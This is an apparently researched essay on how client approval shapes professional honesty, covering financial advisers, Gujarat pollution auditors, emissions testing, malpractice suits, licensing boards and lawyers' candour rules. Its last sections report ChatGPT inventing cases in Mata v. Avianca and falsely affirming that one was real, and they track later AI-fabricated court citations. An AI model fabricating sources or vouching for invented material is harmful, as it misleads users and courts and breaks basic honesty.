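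A careful client could compare the account with a market index, but a clear result can take many years. If the adviser's portfolio typically differs from the index by 6 points in a year, in either direction, it would take about 16 years for a shortfall of 3 points a year to stand out clearly from chance. Checking the fees would be much quicker, since the client can know them in advance.

Complaints also come late. Honda (2025), in *Delayed Detection, Swift Blame*, examined 53,950 disputes between American clients and their advisers from 2000 to 2022. On average, clients complained 46.6 months after buying the product. About a tenth complained within a year, and another tenth took eight years or more. These figures do not show exactly how long misconduct stays hidden, because the trouble may have begun well after the purchase and firms denied 41% of the complaints.

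Clients complained sooner during recessions and when markets were volatile. Honda suggests that large losses lead people to blame their advisers. The evidence is only descriptive, but if he is right, clients who are sold unsuitable funds during a long boom may not complain, and clients may be angry even with careful advisers after a crash.

### Visitors with prepared portfolios

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, tested advisers by sending them trained visitors who posed as clients. The visitors made more than 250 visits in and around Boston, according to Schoar (2015), and asked how to invest their retirement savings. Half were in their thirties and half in their early fifties. They brought different portfolios, some of them unwise:

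| Visitor's portfolio or plan | Was it sensible? | What would pay the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing funds that had recently done well | No | Agreeing |
| Savings in the stock of the visitor's employer | No | Disagreeing |
| A diversified set of cheap index funds | Yes | Disagreeing |

An index fund holds the whole market, or a large part of it, at low cost. Managers of active funds charge more and try to beat the market, but research suggests the average investor does better with index funds. An honest expert would therefore have corrected the first two visitors and left the third alone, while an adviser who only wanted to please would have agreed with everyone.

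On average, the advisers failed to correct the visitors' mistakes, and they often encouraged mistakes that would bring in fees, such as chasing past returns. They strongly urged visitors to move into active funds in half of the visits and encouraged index funds in only 7.5%. They told even visitors with cheap, well-diversified portfolios to change them. When advisers mentioned fees, they usually played them down.

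Advisers argued with the visitors who had invested sensibly, which flattery can't explain. They seem to have been willing to contradict a client when it was profitable. But an adviser who sincerely thought active funds were better would have given much the same advice, so the visits don't show whether the advisers acted from profit or belief.

### How advisers invest their own money

An adviser who recommends expensive funds only for the commission should avoid them in his own account. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) tested this in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, using records from two Canadian firms that covered almost 500,000 clients between 1999 and 2013 and the personal portfolios of 3,276 advisers. The advisers could recommend any mutual fund, and Canadian law did not require them to put their clients' interests first.

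The advisers made the same costly choices for themselves. They traded often, bought funds that had recently done well and strongly preferred active management. The funds in their own portfolios charged 2.43% a year on average, slightly more than the 2.36% their clients paid. After fees and an adjustment for risk, advisers and clients both earned about 3% a year less than they could have from passive investments.

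Linnainmaa and colleagues also studied clients who had to change advisers because the old one had died or retired. They found that advisers influenced how their clients invested, and did not merely attract people who already thought as they did. Clients of the 10% of advisers whose own investments did worst, before fees, earned 1.6 percentage points a year less than clients of the 10% whose investments did best.

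Three findings count against the idea that advisers held these funds just so they could tell clients, "I own this myself". Advisers with large personal portfolios had the most to lose from this tactic, yet they invested even more like their clients than other advisers did. Advisers who left the industry kept buying expensive active funds, although they no longer had clients to persuade. And the average adviser would have earned more by copying his clients, because his own choices were even more extreme than the ones he recommended.

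Most of these advisers therefore seem to have believed their own advice, much as Benjamin Rush believed in bleeding. Linnainmaa and colleagues do not rule out conflicts of interest, which may still influence some advisers or matter more in other countries. An advisory firm could also profit by hiring advisers who sincerely believe in expensive funds.

The two Canadian firms did little such selecting. Their advisers were independent franchisees, and the firms checked only that they met the licensing requirements, so an adviser's survival depended on attracting and keeping clients. In a given year, 98.9% of advisers with more than 100 clients stayed in business, compared with 81.2% of those with five or fewer. Advisers who believe in active funds seem likely to attract more clients, though nobody has shown that they do. An adviser who is excited about a fund that has doubled in value probably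 makes a better impression than one who says that hardly anyone can pick winners. If so, selection by client approval would fill the profession with advisers who are sincerely wrong about active funds.

### Why the remedies differ

Advisers can give the same bad recommendation for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not work for another. Suppose a client wants to put her savings into last year's best technology fund and her adviser agrees. If he agrees because of the commission, a ban on commissions may help. If he privately thinks the fund is a bad choice but is afraid of losing her as a client, the ban will not help much, because she can still take her money elsewhere. If he owns the fund too and thinks it is a good choice, he needs to learn why chasing returns is a mistake. A rule requiring him to put her interests first will not change his advice, because he thinks he is already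 doing so.

The US Council of Economic Advisers concluded in 2015 that removing conflicts of interest from advice would raise returns on retirement accounts by one percentage point a year. Linnainmaa and colleagues expect a smaller gain from regulation, because many advisers would recommend the same funds even without the conflict.

American law has long distinguished two kinds of adviser. Investment advisers are fiduciaries, which means they must put their clients' interests first. Brokers, who mainly carry out transactions, have had to meet a lower standard, which traditionally required only that the investments they sold be suitable for the client. About half of brokers are also registered as investment advisers, and both kinds can call themselves financial advisers, so a client may not know which standard applies.

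Schoar reports that the fiduciaries in the Boston study gave better advice than the advisers who were only brokers. They were less likely to move visitors out of index funds or to reinforce the visitors' mistakes. This is encouraging, but the study did not assign fiduciary duty at random, so the advisers who became fiduciaries may have had different beliefs or pay to begin with.

Mark Egan, an economist who studies advisers' disciplinary records, thinks a fiduciary duty can improve what clients are sold but may do less to prevent outright misconduct, such as fraud or unauthorised trading. In the American Economic Association's interview *Service quality in the financial advisory industry* (2024), he doubts that a higher standard will restrain people who already break the lower one.

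Germany required advisers to explain at the start of a meeting how they are paid. According to Schoar, this had no noticeable effect because advisers can easily overwhelm clients with information. Australia legislated against commissions in 2012, and Britain banned them in 2013. Schoar preferred stronger fiduciary standards, worrying that the British ban would favour advisers tied to a single fund company and encourage other kinds of side payment.

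In 2016 the US Department of Labor extended fiduciary duty to advice on retirement accounts, but an appeals court struck the rule down in 2018. Since 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required brokers to act in the best interest of ordinary customers when making recommendations, a weaker standard than fiduciary duty. Courts in Texas blocked another Department of Labor rule, issued in 2024, before it took effect.

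### What clients gain

The Canadian comparison makes advisers look worse than they are if their clients would not have bought index funds on their own. Some people would have left their savings in the bank. At 2% interest, $100,000 becomes about $149,000 in 20 years. If an adviser persuades such a person to invest in funds that return 4% after costs, the client ends up with about $219,000. The client has paid far more than an index fund would have cost, but has about $70,000 more than if the money had stayed in the bank.

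Egan also points out that, besides choosing funds, advisers help people work out how much to save for retirement or a child's education, and reassure clients when markets fall. A client who would otherwise have sold everything in a crash may have good reason to be grateful. Linnainmaa and colleagues suggest that advisers who invest as their clients do may earn the trust that makes people willing to take sensible risks.

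These benefits are harder to measure than fees, because nobody can observe what the same client would have done alone. Investors without advisers also chase returns and buy expensive funds, but Linnainmaa and colleagues cite several studies in which funds sold by brokers and accounts directed by advisers did worse than investments people managed for themselves. Clients' approval may track the reassurance fairly well, since they know whether they feel less anxious, but be a very poor guide to the cost.

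### Advisers with misconduct records

Poor advice is usually legal, so an adviser can recommend overpriced funds for a whole career and keep a clean record. Misconduct is a narrower failure, and it should damage an adviser's reputation because American advisers' disciplinary records are public. They are listed on BrokerCheck, a website run by FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body.

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used these records to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. They counted only six of FINRA's 23 disclosure categories as misconduct, including criminal convictions, regulatory offences, dismissals after allegations and customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award. By this measure, 7.28% of advisers had a record of misconduct. The median settlement was $40,000.

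Kevin Carroll of SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, disputed the figure in *Flawed Report Overstates Advisor Misconduct*, calling the claims "overly broad and inflated". Firms may settle some weak complaints to avoid the cost of fighting them, but Egan and colleagues found similar patterns when they counted only clearer cases of dishonesty, such as fraud and unauthorised activity. Repeat misconduct was also too common to be mostly bad luck. Between a quarter and a third of advisers with a record had offended more than once, compared with about 2% expected by chance.

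Firms punished misconduct fairly severely, but other firms undid part of the punishment:

| | Advisers with new misconduct | Other advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Left their firm within a year | 48% | 19% |
| Of those who left, found another job in the industry within a year | 44% | 52% |

Of every 100 advisers with new misconduct, 52 stayed at their firm, 21 moved to another firm and 27 left the industry. Those who moved went to firms that paid nearly $15,000 a year less than the firms that hired their former colleagues. Their new firms also employed more advisers with records of misconduct, and firms of this kind were less likely to dismiss people for new offences.

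Misconduct was concentrated in certain firms and counties. Almost one in five advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a record of misconduct, compared with one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary households, and in counties where people were older, richer and less likely to have been to college. Egan and colleagues think that some firms in effect specialise in clients who do not know that misconduct records exist or how to read them, while others use a reputation for honesty to attract better-informed clients.

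Checking the records would help those clients avoid some of the misconduct, but not most of it. Advisers with a record of misconduct were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit it again. Since they made up about 7% of advisers, they would account for roughly a third of new cases, and advisers with clean records would account for the rest.

### Where reputation works

Reputation has more effect on advisers whose clients pay attention. In *Misconduct and Market Implications of Honest Advisers' Decisions*, Gelman and Shoham (2026) studied American advisers from 2004 to 2019, about 90% of whom had no disciplinary history. After misconduct at their firm, 17.8% of advisers with clean records left within a year, compared with 15.3% when there had been no misconduct. Advisers with disciplinary records hardly reacted.

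Several details suggest that the honest advisers were protecting their reputations. They were more likely to leave when the misconduct happened nearby or appeared in the news, and when they served sophisticated clients. Leaving was also practical, since roughly 40% of clients' assets follow an adviser to a new firm. Those who left tended to choose firms with less misconduct.

Honest advisers who left after misconduct at their firms protected their reputations, but their leaving did not remove dishonest advisers from the industry. In counties where more honest advisers left, firms that tolerated misconduct hired more advisers with records of misconduct. The clients who stayed with those firms, often the ones least able to judge advisers, had fewer honest advisers to choose from.

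Clients can look up an adviser's record, but publicity can help when they don't. In 2016 Egan and colleagues published a list of the 20 large firms with the highest rates of misconduct. Their later paper, *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (2024), reports that about one in 15 advisers has a history of serious misconduct. The share of advisers with a record had fallen from about 12.3% to 11% at the named firms, but had barely changed at the next 20 firms, which the list had left out. Some of the improvement may have happened anyway, since the worst performers in any ranking tend to move back towards the average. But one of the named firms said publicly that it was getting rid of repeat offenders.

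## Auditors paid by the firms they inspect

A factory owner who has to hire an auditor to measure the factory's pollution may prefer a false report, whereas clients of financial advisers want good advice even if they can't recognise it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists changed who chose and paid the auditors at some factories and kept the old arrangement at others. Because members of the same profession audited both groups, the experiment is a fairly direct test of how needing a client's approval affects professional work.

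### The audit market in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's Pollution Control Board. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and sent a report to the factory and the board.

The system had safeguards on paper. Each audit team needed members with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. Teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

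Regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the audit reports were unreliable (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples. Factories could shop around for a lenient auditor, so an auditor known for strictness risked losing customers.

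### Four changes to the rules

The experiment covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists randomly chose 233 of them for new rules, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and leave a small profit.
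3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck but not where it would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of the factories that had hired their own auditors, without warning those auditors beforehand. The results did not affect anyone's pay.

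### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At factories that hired their own auditors, 93% of the auditors' readings were within the limit, and 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit.

The colleges' readings are evidence against two explanations for this bunching that don't involve fraud. If factories were spending just enough on filters to stay legal, or if officials had set the limit at a level most factories could barely meet, the colleges' readings should have bunched in the same place. Only 19% of them fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit.

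The colleges also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported. Even when a factory had nothing to hide, some auditors seem to have certified it without measuring, because making up a plausible figure costs less.

Across all pollutants, 56% of the colleges' readings at these factories were within the limits, but the share in the auditors' reports was 29 percentage points higher. Under the new rules, this gap shrank by roughly 80%, to about five points. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just under the limit, while only 14% of the colleges' readings fell in that range.

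Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Duflo and her colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms. The comparison does not follow individual inspectors, so a firm could have sent its most careful staff to the factories where someone might check. But in that case the firm knew how to do honest work and was choosing where to do it.

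### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups, including factories that had never filed a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could have been due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' own research network, puts the overall reduction at 28%.

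The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. The board's penalties probably explain this. The board threatened to close a factory or cut off its power over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports therefore put the worst polluters at the greatest risk of these penalties.

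The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting, because the estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Limiting their influence lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

### Which changes mattered

The economists introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They doubt that any would have worked well alone. Higher pay without rechecks would have let auditors keep the extra money without doing more work. Without random assignment, factories would still have chosen their auditors, giving auditors a reason to be lenient even with rechecks. And assigned auditors would still have been tempted to skip sampling if their fee did not cover its cost.

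The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other new rules, which makes its effect easier to study separately. At the start of the second year, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at factories under the new rules, relative to the others. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, but the researchers had not randomised its timing, and something else could have changed that season. The new rules had already raised reported pollution before the bonus began, so the bonus cannot explain the whole effect.

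The same audit firms reported differently at different factories, so the improvement can't be due only to firms knowing that they were in a study. The idea that higher fees improved the work by making the firms richer also fits poorly, since richer firms should have become more accurate everywhere.

Under the new rules, the auditors still had to please someone, but their fees now came from people who wanted accurate readings and could check them. The experiment therefore shows how much auditors' behavior depends on what the person paying them wants and can verify. It does not show how auditors behave when nobody's approval matters.

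Gujarat extended random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that officials could not choose the auditors either. Factories still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. According to 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, the revised scheme cited it. India has since issued national audit rules that provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Experts quoted in Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) warn that the national system will depend on keeping auditors independent.

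### Rivalry between vehicle testing stations

Many governments have private garages test car emissions, and drivers choose which garage to visit. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete by charging less. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the next year, and the station stood to lose repair work worth far more than the test.

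Stations with more rivals nearby passed a larger share of cars, even after the researchers allowed for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. The effect was small. About 700 of every 10,000 cars failed, and one more rival within a fifth of a mile would have meant about nine fewer failures.

The stations' locations were not random, but two details suggest that competition made stations more lenient. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police departments and universities, did not pass more cars when there were more stations nearby. Competition also mattered mainly for cars built before 2001, for which the rules made it easier to hide a fault by erasing the car's computer records.

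Barahona, Montero and Skorin found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may test cars in each town. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (2026), they followed cars at least ten years old in 13 local markets where the government let in a new competitor. After the competitor arrived, cars became nearly ten percentage points more likely to pass the full inspection at the existing stations. The pass rate for the emissions part rose from 90% to about 95%, so about half as many cars failed it. Pass rates began to rise about six months before the new station opened, perhaps because the existing stations wanted a reputation for easy passes.

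The effect was largest where a single firm had previously had a monopoly. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most stations already had many competitors and one more made little difference. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, a city with many competing stations, they also found almost no effect.

The researchers estimate that local air pollution rose by about 20% after a competitor entered. That seems like a lot for a change in the results of perhaps one emissions test in 20. The government mostly added stations where the number of vehicles was growing, so extra traffic may account for some of the increase. The change in pass rates is better evidence, because the researchers could compare the same car at the same firm before and after the competitor entered.

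Tougher standards do not necessarily prevent leniency. Pierce and Snyder report in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect.

### Why competition helps bakers and corrupts inspectors

Competition usually improves a service by giving customers more of what they want. In emissions testing, however, drivers want a certificate, and other people breathe most of the exhaust. A testing station that does its job and fails dirty cars therefore loses customers to its competitors.

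Suppose a town has one testing station and 1,000 old cars, 100 of which should fail. The station's owner can fail all 100 without losing business, because the drivers have nowhere else to go. If a second station opens and passes every car, those 100 drivers will probably switch. The first owner must then become lenient or lose a tenth of her customers, even though nobody has offered her a bribe.

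Two honest stations could share the same customers without risking their licences, but neither can count on the other to stay honest. Barahona and colleagues therefore recommend giving each local market to a single firm, which would compete for the contract but not for individual drivers. Where that is impractical, they suggest assigning drivers to stations, much as the economists in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories.

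### When the client wants good work

The Gujarat experiment suggests that professional training and norms are not enough to keep work sound. The auditors had relevant degrees and could lose their certificates, but they still falsified reports. The same audit firms reported much more truthfully when the factories no longer chose or paid them.

Auditing in Gujarat may be an extreme case, though. It was a young trade in which everyone expected false reports, so its norms were probably weaker than those of medicine. An honest auditor who charged the full cost of an audit would also have struggled to find customers.

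Some factories seemed to value accuracy. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the accuracy of 17 auditors whom factories had hired themselves. The worst understated pollution by about 1.5 standard deviations, while a few were roughly accurate. Factories with more accurate auditors faced fewer costly penalties from the board and seem to have paid somewhat higher fees, though that difference could be due to chance. The economists suggest that cleaner factories hired these auditors because the board would believe their reports. The sample is small, but the results fit the view that honest work can survive when a client benefits from it and someone else can recognise it.

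A patient with chest pain usually wants the truth, unlike the owner of a polluting factory, so the experiment gives no reason to expect doctors to invent test results for such patients. It is less informative about doctors' honest mistakes, or about advisers who please clients with bad advice that both believe.

Clients can also want both the truth and a false certificate. A driver has good reason to want to know about worn brakes, yet in Chile pass rates rose about as much for safety checks as for emissions checks. The researchers found no increase in accidents. One explanation they offer is that drivers still learned about the faults and repaired them or drove more carefully. An inspector could please such a driver by mentioning the brakes and passing the car anyway. A doctor may face a similar choice when a patient wants an accurate diagnosis for himself and an exaggerated one for his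 employer.

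## Malpractice suits, licensing boards and duties to courts

Auditors in Gujarat could lose their certificates for filing false reports, but the threat had little effect while factories chose and paid them. Doctors and lawyers work under similar threats. A patient can sue for negligence, a board can withdraw a licence, and a judge can punish a lawyer who misleads the court. If these threats are what keep professionals competent, their good work owes little to their clients' approval.

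| Check | Who starts it | What they must show | Usual sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence suit | An injured patient or client | Work below the accepted standard caused the injury | Compensation, mostly paid by an insurer |
| Licensing board | The board, often after a complaint or a report from a hospital or insurer | Incompetent, abusive or illegal conduct | Limits on practice, suspension or loss of the licence |
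| Duty to the court | The opposing lawyer or the judge | A knowing falsehood, or a failure to check before filing | A fine, a rejected brief, suspension or referral to the bar |

Someone has to be unhappy enough to bring a negligence suit, though the patient's opinion does not decide the outcome. Patients who like their doctor, or who don't know that a mistake caused their injury, will probably never sue.

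### Injuries that never lead to a claim

For the Harvard Medical Practice Study, doctors reviewed the records of about 30,000 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. Medical care had injured 3.7% of the patients, and negligence caused 27% of those injuries, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (2011). Negligence therefore injured about one patient in 100.

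Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched these records with malpractice claims from across the state. Of 280 patients with negligent injuries, eight had filed a claim. The rate was 1.53% when weighted to represent the whole state.

The statewide totals look better, with an estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims. But most of the claims in the sample came from patients who had no injury that met the study's definition of negligence. The Doctors Company's *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate* points out that the reviewers found no evidence of a medical injury in 26 of the 51 claims. The company insures doctors against such claims, so it has an interest in making them look baseless, and 51 is a small sample. Still, Localio and colleagues concluded that litigation rarely identifies substandard care.

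A larger study of claims was more favorable to the courts. For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. The doctors judged that 63% of the claims involved an injury caused by medical error.

| Reviewers' judgement | Claims | Share paid | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
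| Injury caused by error | 889 | 73% | $521,560 |
| Injury without error | 515 | 28% | $313,205 |

The share of claims in which patients received payment rose with the strength of the evidence of error, from 19% when the reviewer saw little or no evidence to 84% when the reviewer was virtually certain of an error. The reviewers could see how each claim had ended, which may have influenced their judgements, although they were told to ignore it.

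Claims therefore seem to be resolved roughly correctly, but few people with good grounds for a claim make one. If 1.53% of negligently injured patients file a claim and 73% of those receive payment, only about one in 90 gets any money. This figure is rough because the two studies covered different years and counted slightly different things. For every dollar of compensation, lawyers, experts and courts cost another 54 cents. Claims closed five years after the injury on average, so a doctor will not learn much from the outcome of one case.

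### Soldiers who could not sue

A rare penalty can still make people careful if it is large enough. By the same rough figures, compensation averages about $5,800 per negligent injury, even though most lead to no payment. Insurers usually pay, but a doctor who is sued still faces years of litigation and a permanent record of any payment.

To find out whether the threat of a malpractice suit changes how doctors work, researchers need to compare patients who can sue with similar patients who cannot. Settings that allow this comparison are rare, as NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) explains. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found one in the American military. Active-duty soldiers could not sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but their spouses and children could. Both groups could sue a civilian hospital.

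Soldiers who choose a civilian hospital may differ from those who stay on base, so the economists also studied base hospital closures, which forced patients to go elsewhere. Soldiers gained the right to sue when their base hospital closed, while their families had always had it. If soldiers' treatment changed more than their families' did, the right to sue is a likely reason.

Economists found that spending on hospital stays was about 5% lower when patients could not sue, with no measurable harm to patients. They call the evidence suggestive. In the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they say much of the difference seems to come from fewer diagnostic tests.

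Doctors do respond to the threat of a suit, but the extra care seems to do patients little good. This counts against the idea that fear of suits keeps hospital care sound, though it doesn't show that doctors would work equally well if nobody could ever sue. Doctors on base also treated soldiers' families, who could sue, and may have kept the same habits with everyone. Soldiers are mostly young and fit, too, so slightly worse care might not show up in their health.

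### How often boards act

Oshel and Steinbrook (2024), in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, counted how often American boards took action that clearly limited a doctor's ability to practise, such as revoking or suspending a licence. They left out probation because boards can't enforce most of its conditions. They wrote the report for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants boards to be stricter.

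From 2021 to 2023, boards took an average of 0.81 serious actions a year for every 1,000 doctors, down from 0.92 in 2019 to 2021. At that rate, fewer than 3% of doctors would face one in a 35-year career.

The rate of serious disciplinary actions varies widely by board. Ohio's took 1.82 per 1,000 doctors and neighbouring Indiana's took 0.17. Differences in the quality of doctors surely can't explain a gap that large, so either Indiana's board lets many bad doctors keep practising, as Oshel and Steinbrook assume, or Ohio's is too harsh.

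They also cite a federal study which estimated that 59,000 Medicare patients suffered preventable harm in hospital in October 2008. Nearly half of these cases involved substandard care. Boards now take about 100 serious actions a month against doctors of every kind. They shouldn't take serious action in every case, since a single mistake is rarely a good reason to end a career, but they clearly do not act on most bad care.

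Malpractice suits might still be useful if they stopped the doctors who repeatedly do harm. *Changes in Practice among Physicians with Malpractice Claims* (2019), by David Studdert and other researchers, found that about 2% of doctors had two or more paid claims between 2003 and 2015, and that they accounted for 39% of all paid claims. More than 90% of doctors with at least five paid claims were still practising. Some of them work in risky specialties such as neurosurgery, where even good doctors face more suits, but this probably doesn't explain every case.

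Others can act on a professional's bad record when the licensing board does not. Hospitals must check a national data bank of disciplinary actions and malpractice payments before they appoint a doctor, and at least every two years afterwards. Patients cannot look up a doctor in that data bank, but clients of American financial advisers can look up an adviser's disciplinary record.

Lawyers are about as unlikely to lose their licences. American bars publicly discipline about two in every 1,000 lawyers each year, according to American Bar Association surveys. That figure includes reprimands, which leave the lawyer free to practise.

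### A duty against the client's wishes

American states adopt the ABA's model rules of conduct with changes of their own. Rule 3.3 requires candour towards the court. The version in the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985) forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law to a court, failing to correct an earlier one, or offering evidence they know to be false. It also requires them to disclose binding legal authority that directly hurts the client's case, if the other side has not.

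Suppose a tenant's case rests on an old decision that the state's highest court overruled last month, and the landlord's lawyer has not noticed. The tenant would much rather her own lawyer kept quiet, but he has to tell the judge.

The duty also applies when the client has lied. Under the Texas version, described in the University of Houston Law Center's *III. Advocate*, a lawyer who learns that important evidence was false must first try to persuade the client to correct it. If the client refuses, the lawyer must correct it anyway, by disclosing the truth if necessary. A lawyer who does this will probably lose the client's approval and may lose the client as well.

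The rule still allows lawyers to be loyal to their clients. According to a comment published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, a lawyer does not have to give a disinterested account of the law. The lawyer can choose the most favourable arguments as long as they are honest.

Most of Rule 3.3 covers only what a lawyer does knowingly, so a lawyer who carelessly cites a false precedent may not break it until he learns that the precedent is false. In federal civil cases, Rule 11 covers carelessness too, because a lawyer who signs a document certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports what he says.

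### The invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had suspended the deadline, and he asked ChatGPT for supporting cases. ChatGPT made some up, and Schwartz put them in a brief, which his colleague Peter LoDuca signed after checking it only for style.

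According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Castel could not find several of them either, so he ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They sent excerpts, which ChatGPT had also made up. They admitted the truth a month later, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished.

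Mata's approval would not have revealed any of this. He wanted an argument that his claim was not too late, and the brief contained one, with what looked like support from federal courts. A careful lawyer might have told him that his case was weak, which he would have liked less. Avianca's lawyers found the problem because they had a reason to check the cases and knew how to do it.

Schwartz was in much the same position as his client, except that he could have checked the cases himself. He had asked ChatGPT for helpful cases and received them. When he asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT replied that it was, but he had failed to find the full text of that case before the excerpts went to the court.

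Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm $5,000, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, and made them write to each judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed an invented opinion. They also had to send Mata the sanctions order and a transcript of the hearing, according to Justia's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023). Castel noted that the outcome might have been quite different if they had owned up as soon as Avianca questioned the cases.

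### More than 2,300 cases

People kept relying on AI-invented material in court despite the publicity, which many had expected to warn other lawyers. The programmer Simon Willison had expected this too, and in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he calls his assumption naive. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that it had about 712 decisions in December 2025, some 90% of them from that year. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

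Most of these decisions concern people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). In October, the legal software company Vaquill AI (2026) counted 587 American entries that involved lawyers, including 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to that point. Only 116 of them recorded a professional sanction. When a lawyer had to pay money, the median amount was $3,000.

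Opposing lawyers and judges still find many of the false citations. In a New York case, a judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed him, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In a Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the court found the false citations itself.

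If both sides rely on AI, the judge may be the only one left to notice. In *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, Amir (2026) reports on a judge who removed the lawyers on both sides for relying on AI. Judges can fail too. Charlotin's database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as the source of invented citations in a Georgia criminal case. The state's Supreme Court threw out the trial court's order and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

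Opposing lawyers are a good check on claims that go too far in a client's favour, but they have every reason to say nothing about mistakes that hurt the client. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest AI models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. The judge may not notice such mistakes, and the client usually can't recognise them.

### Separating deterrence from detection

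Suits, boards and courts catch only a small share of bad work, at least in medicine, where researchers have measured it. A defender of these checks can reply that they mainly work by deterrence, so the failures they prevent never appear in any count. This could well be true, but the number of people caught cannot show it. For invented citations,

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with inventions × share of those caught.

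Pfefferkorn points out in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the number of such filings rose steeply after *Mata*, even though courts issued special orders and bars offered training. But lawyers were also using AI far more, and judges had learned what to look for. Sanctions may have made each lawyer more careful even as the total rose.

In 2026 the count began to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for roughly the first half of the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, though supporters of sanctions might see deterrence finally taking effect. Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin adds recent decisions he has not yet found.

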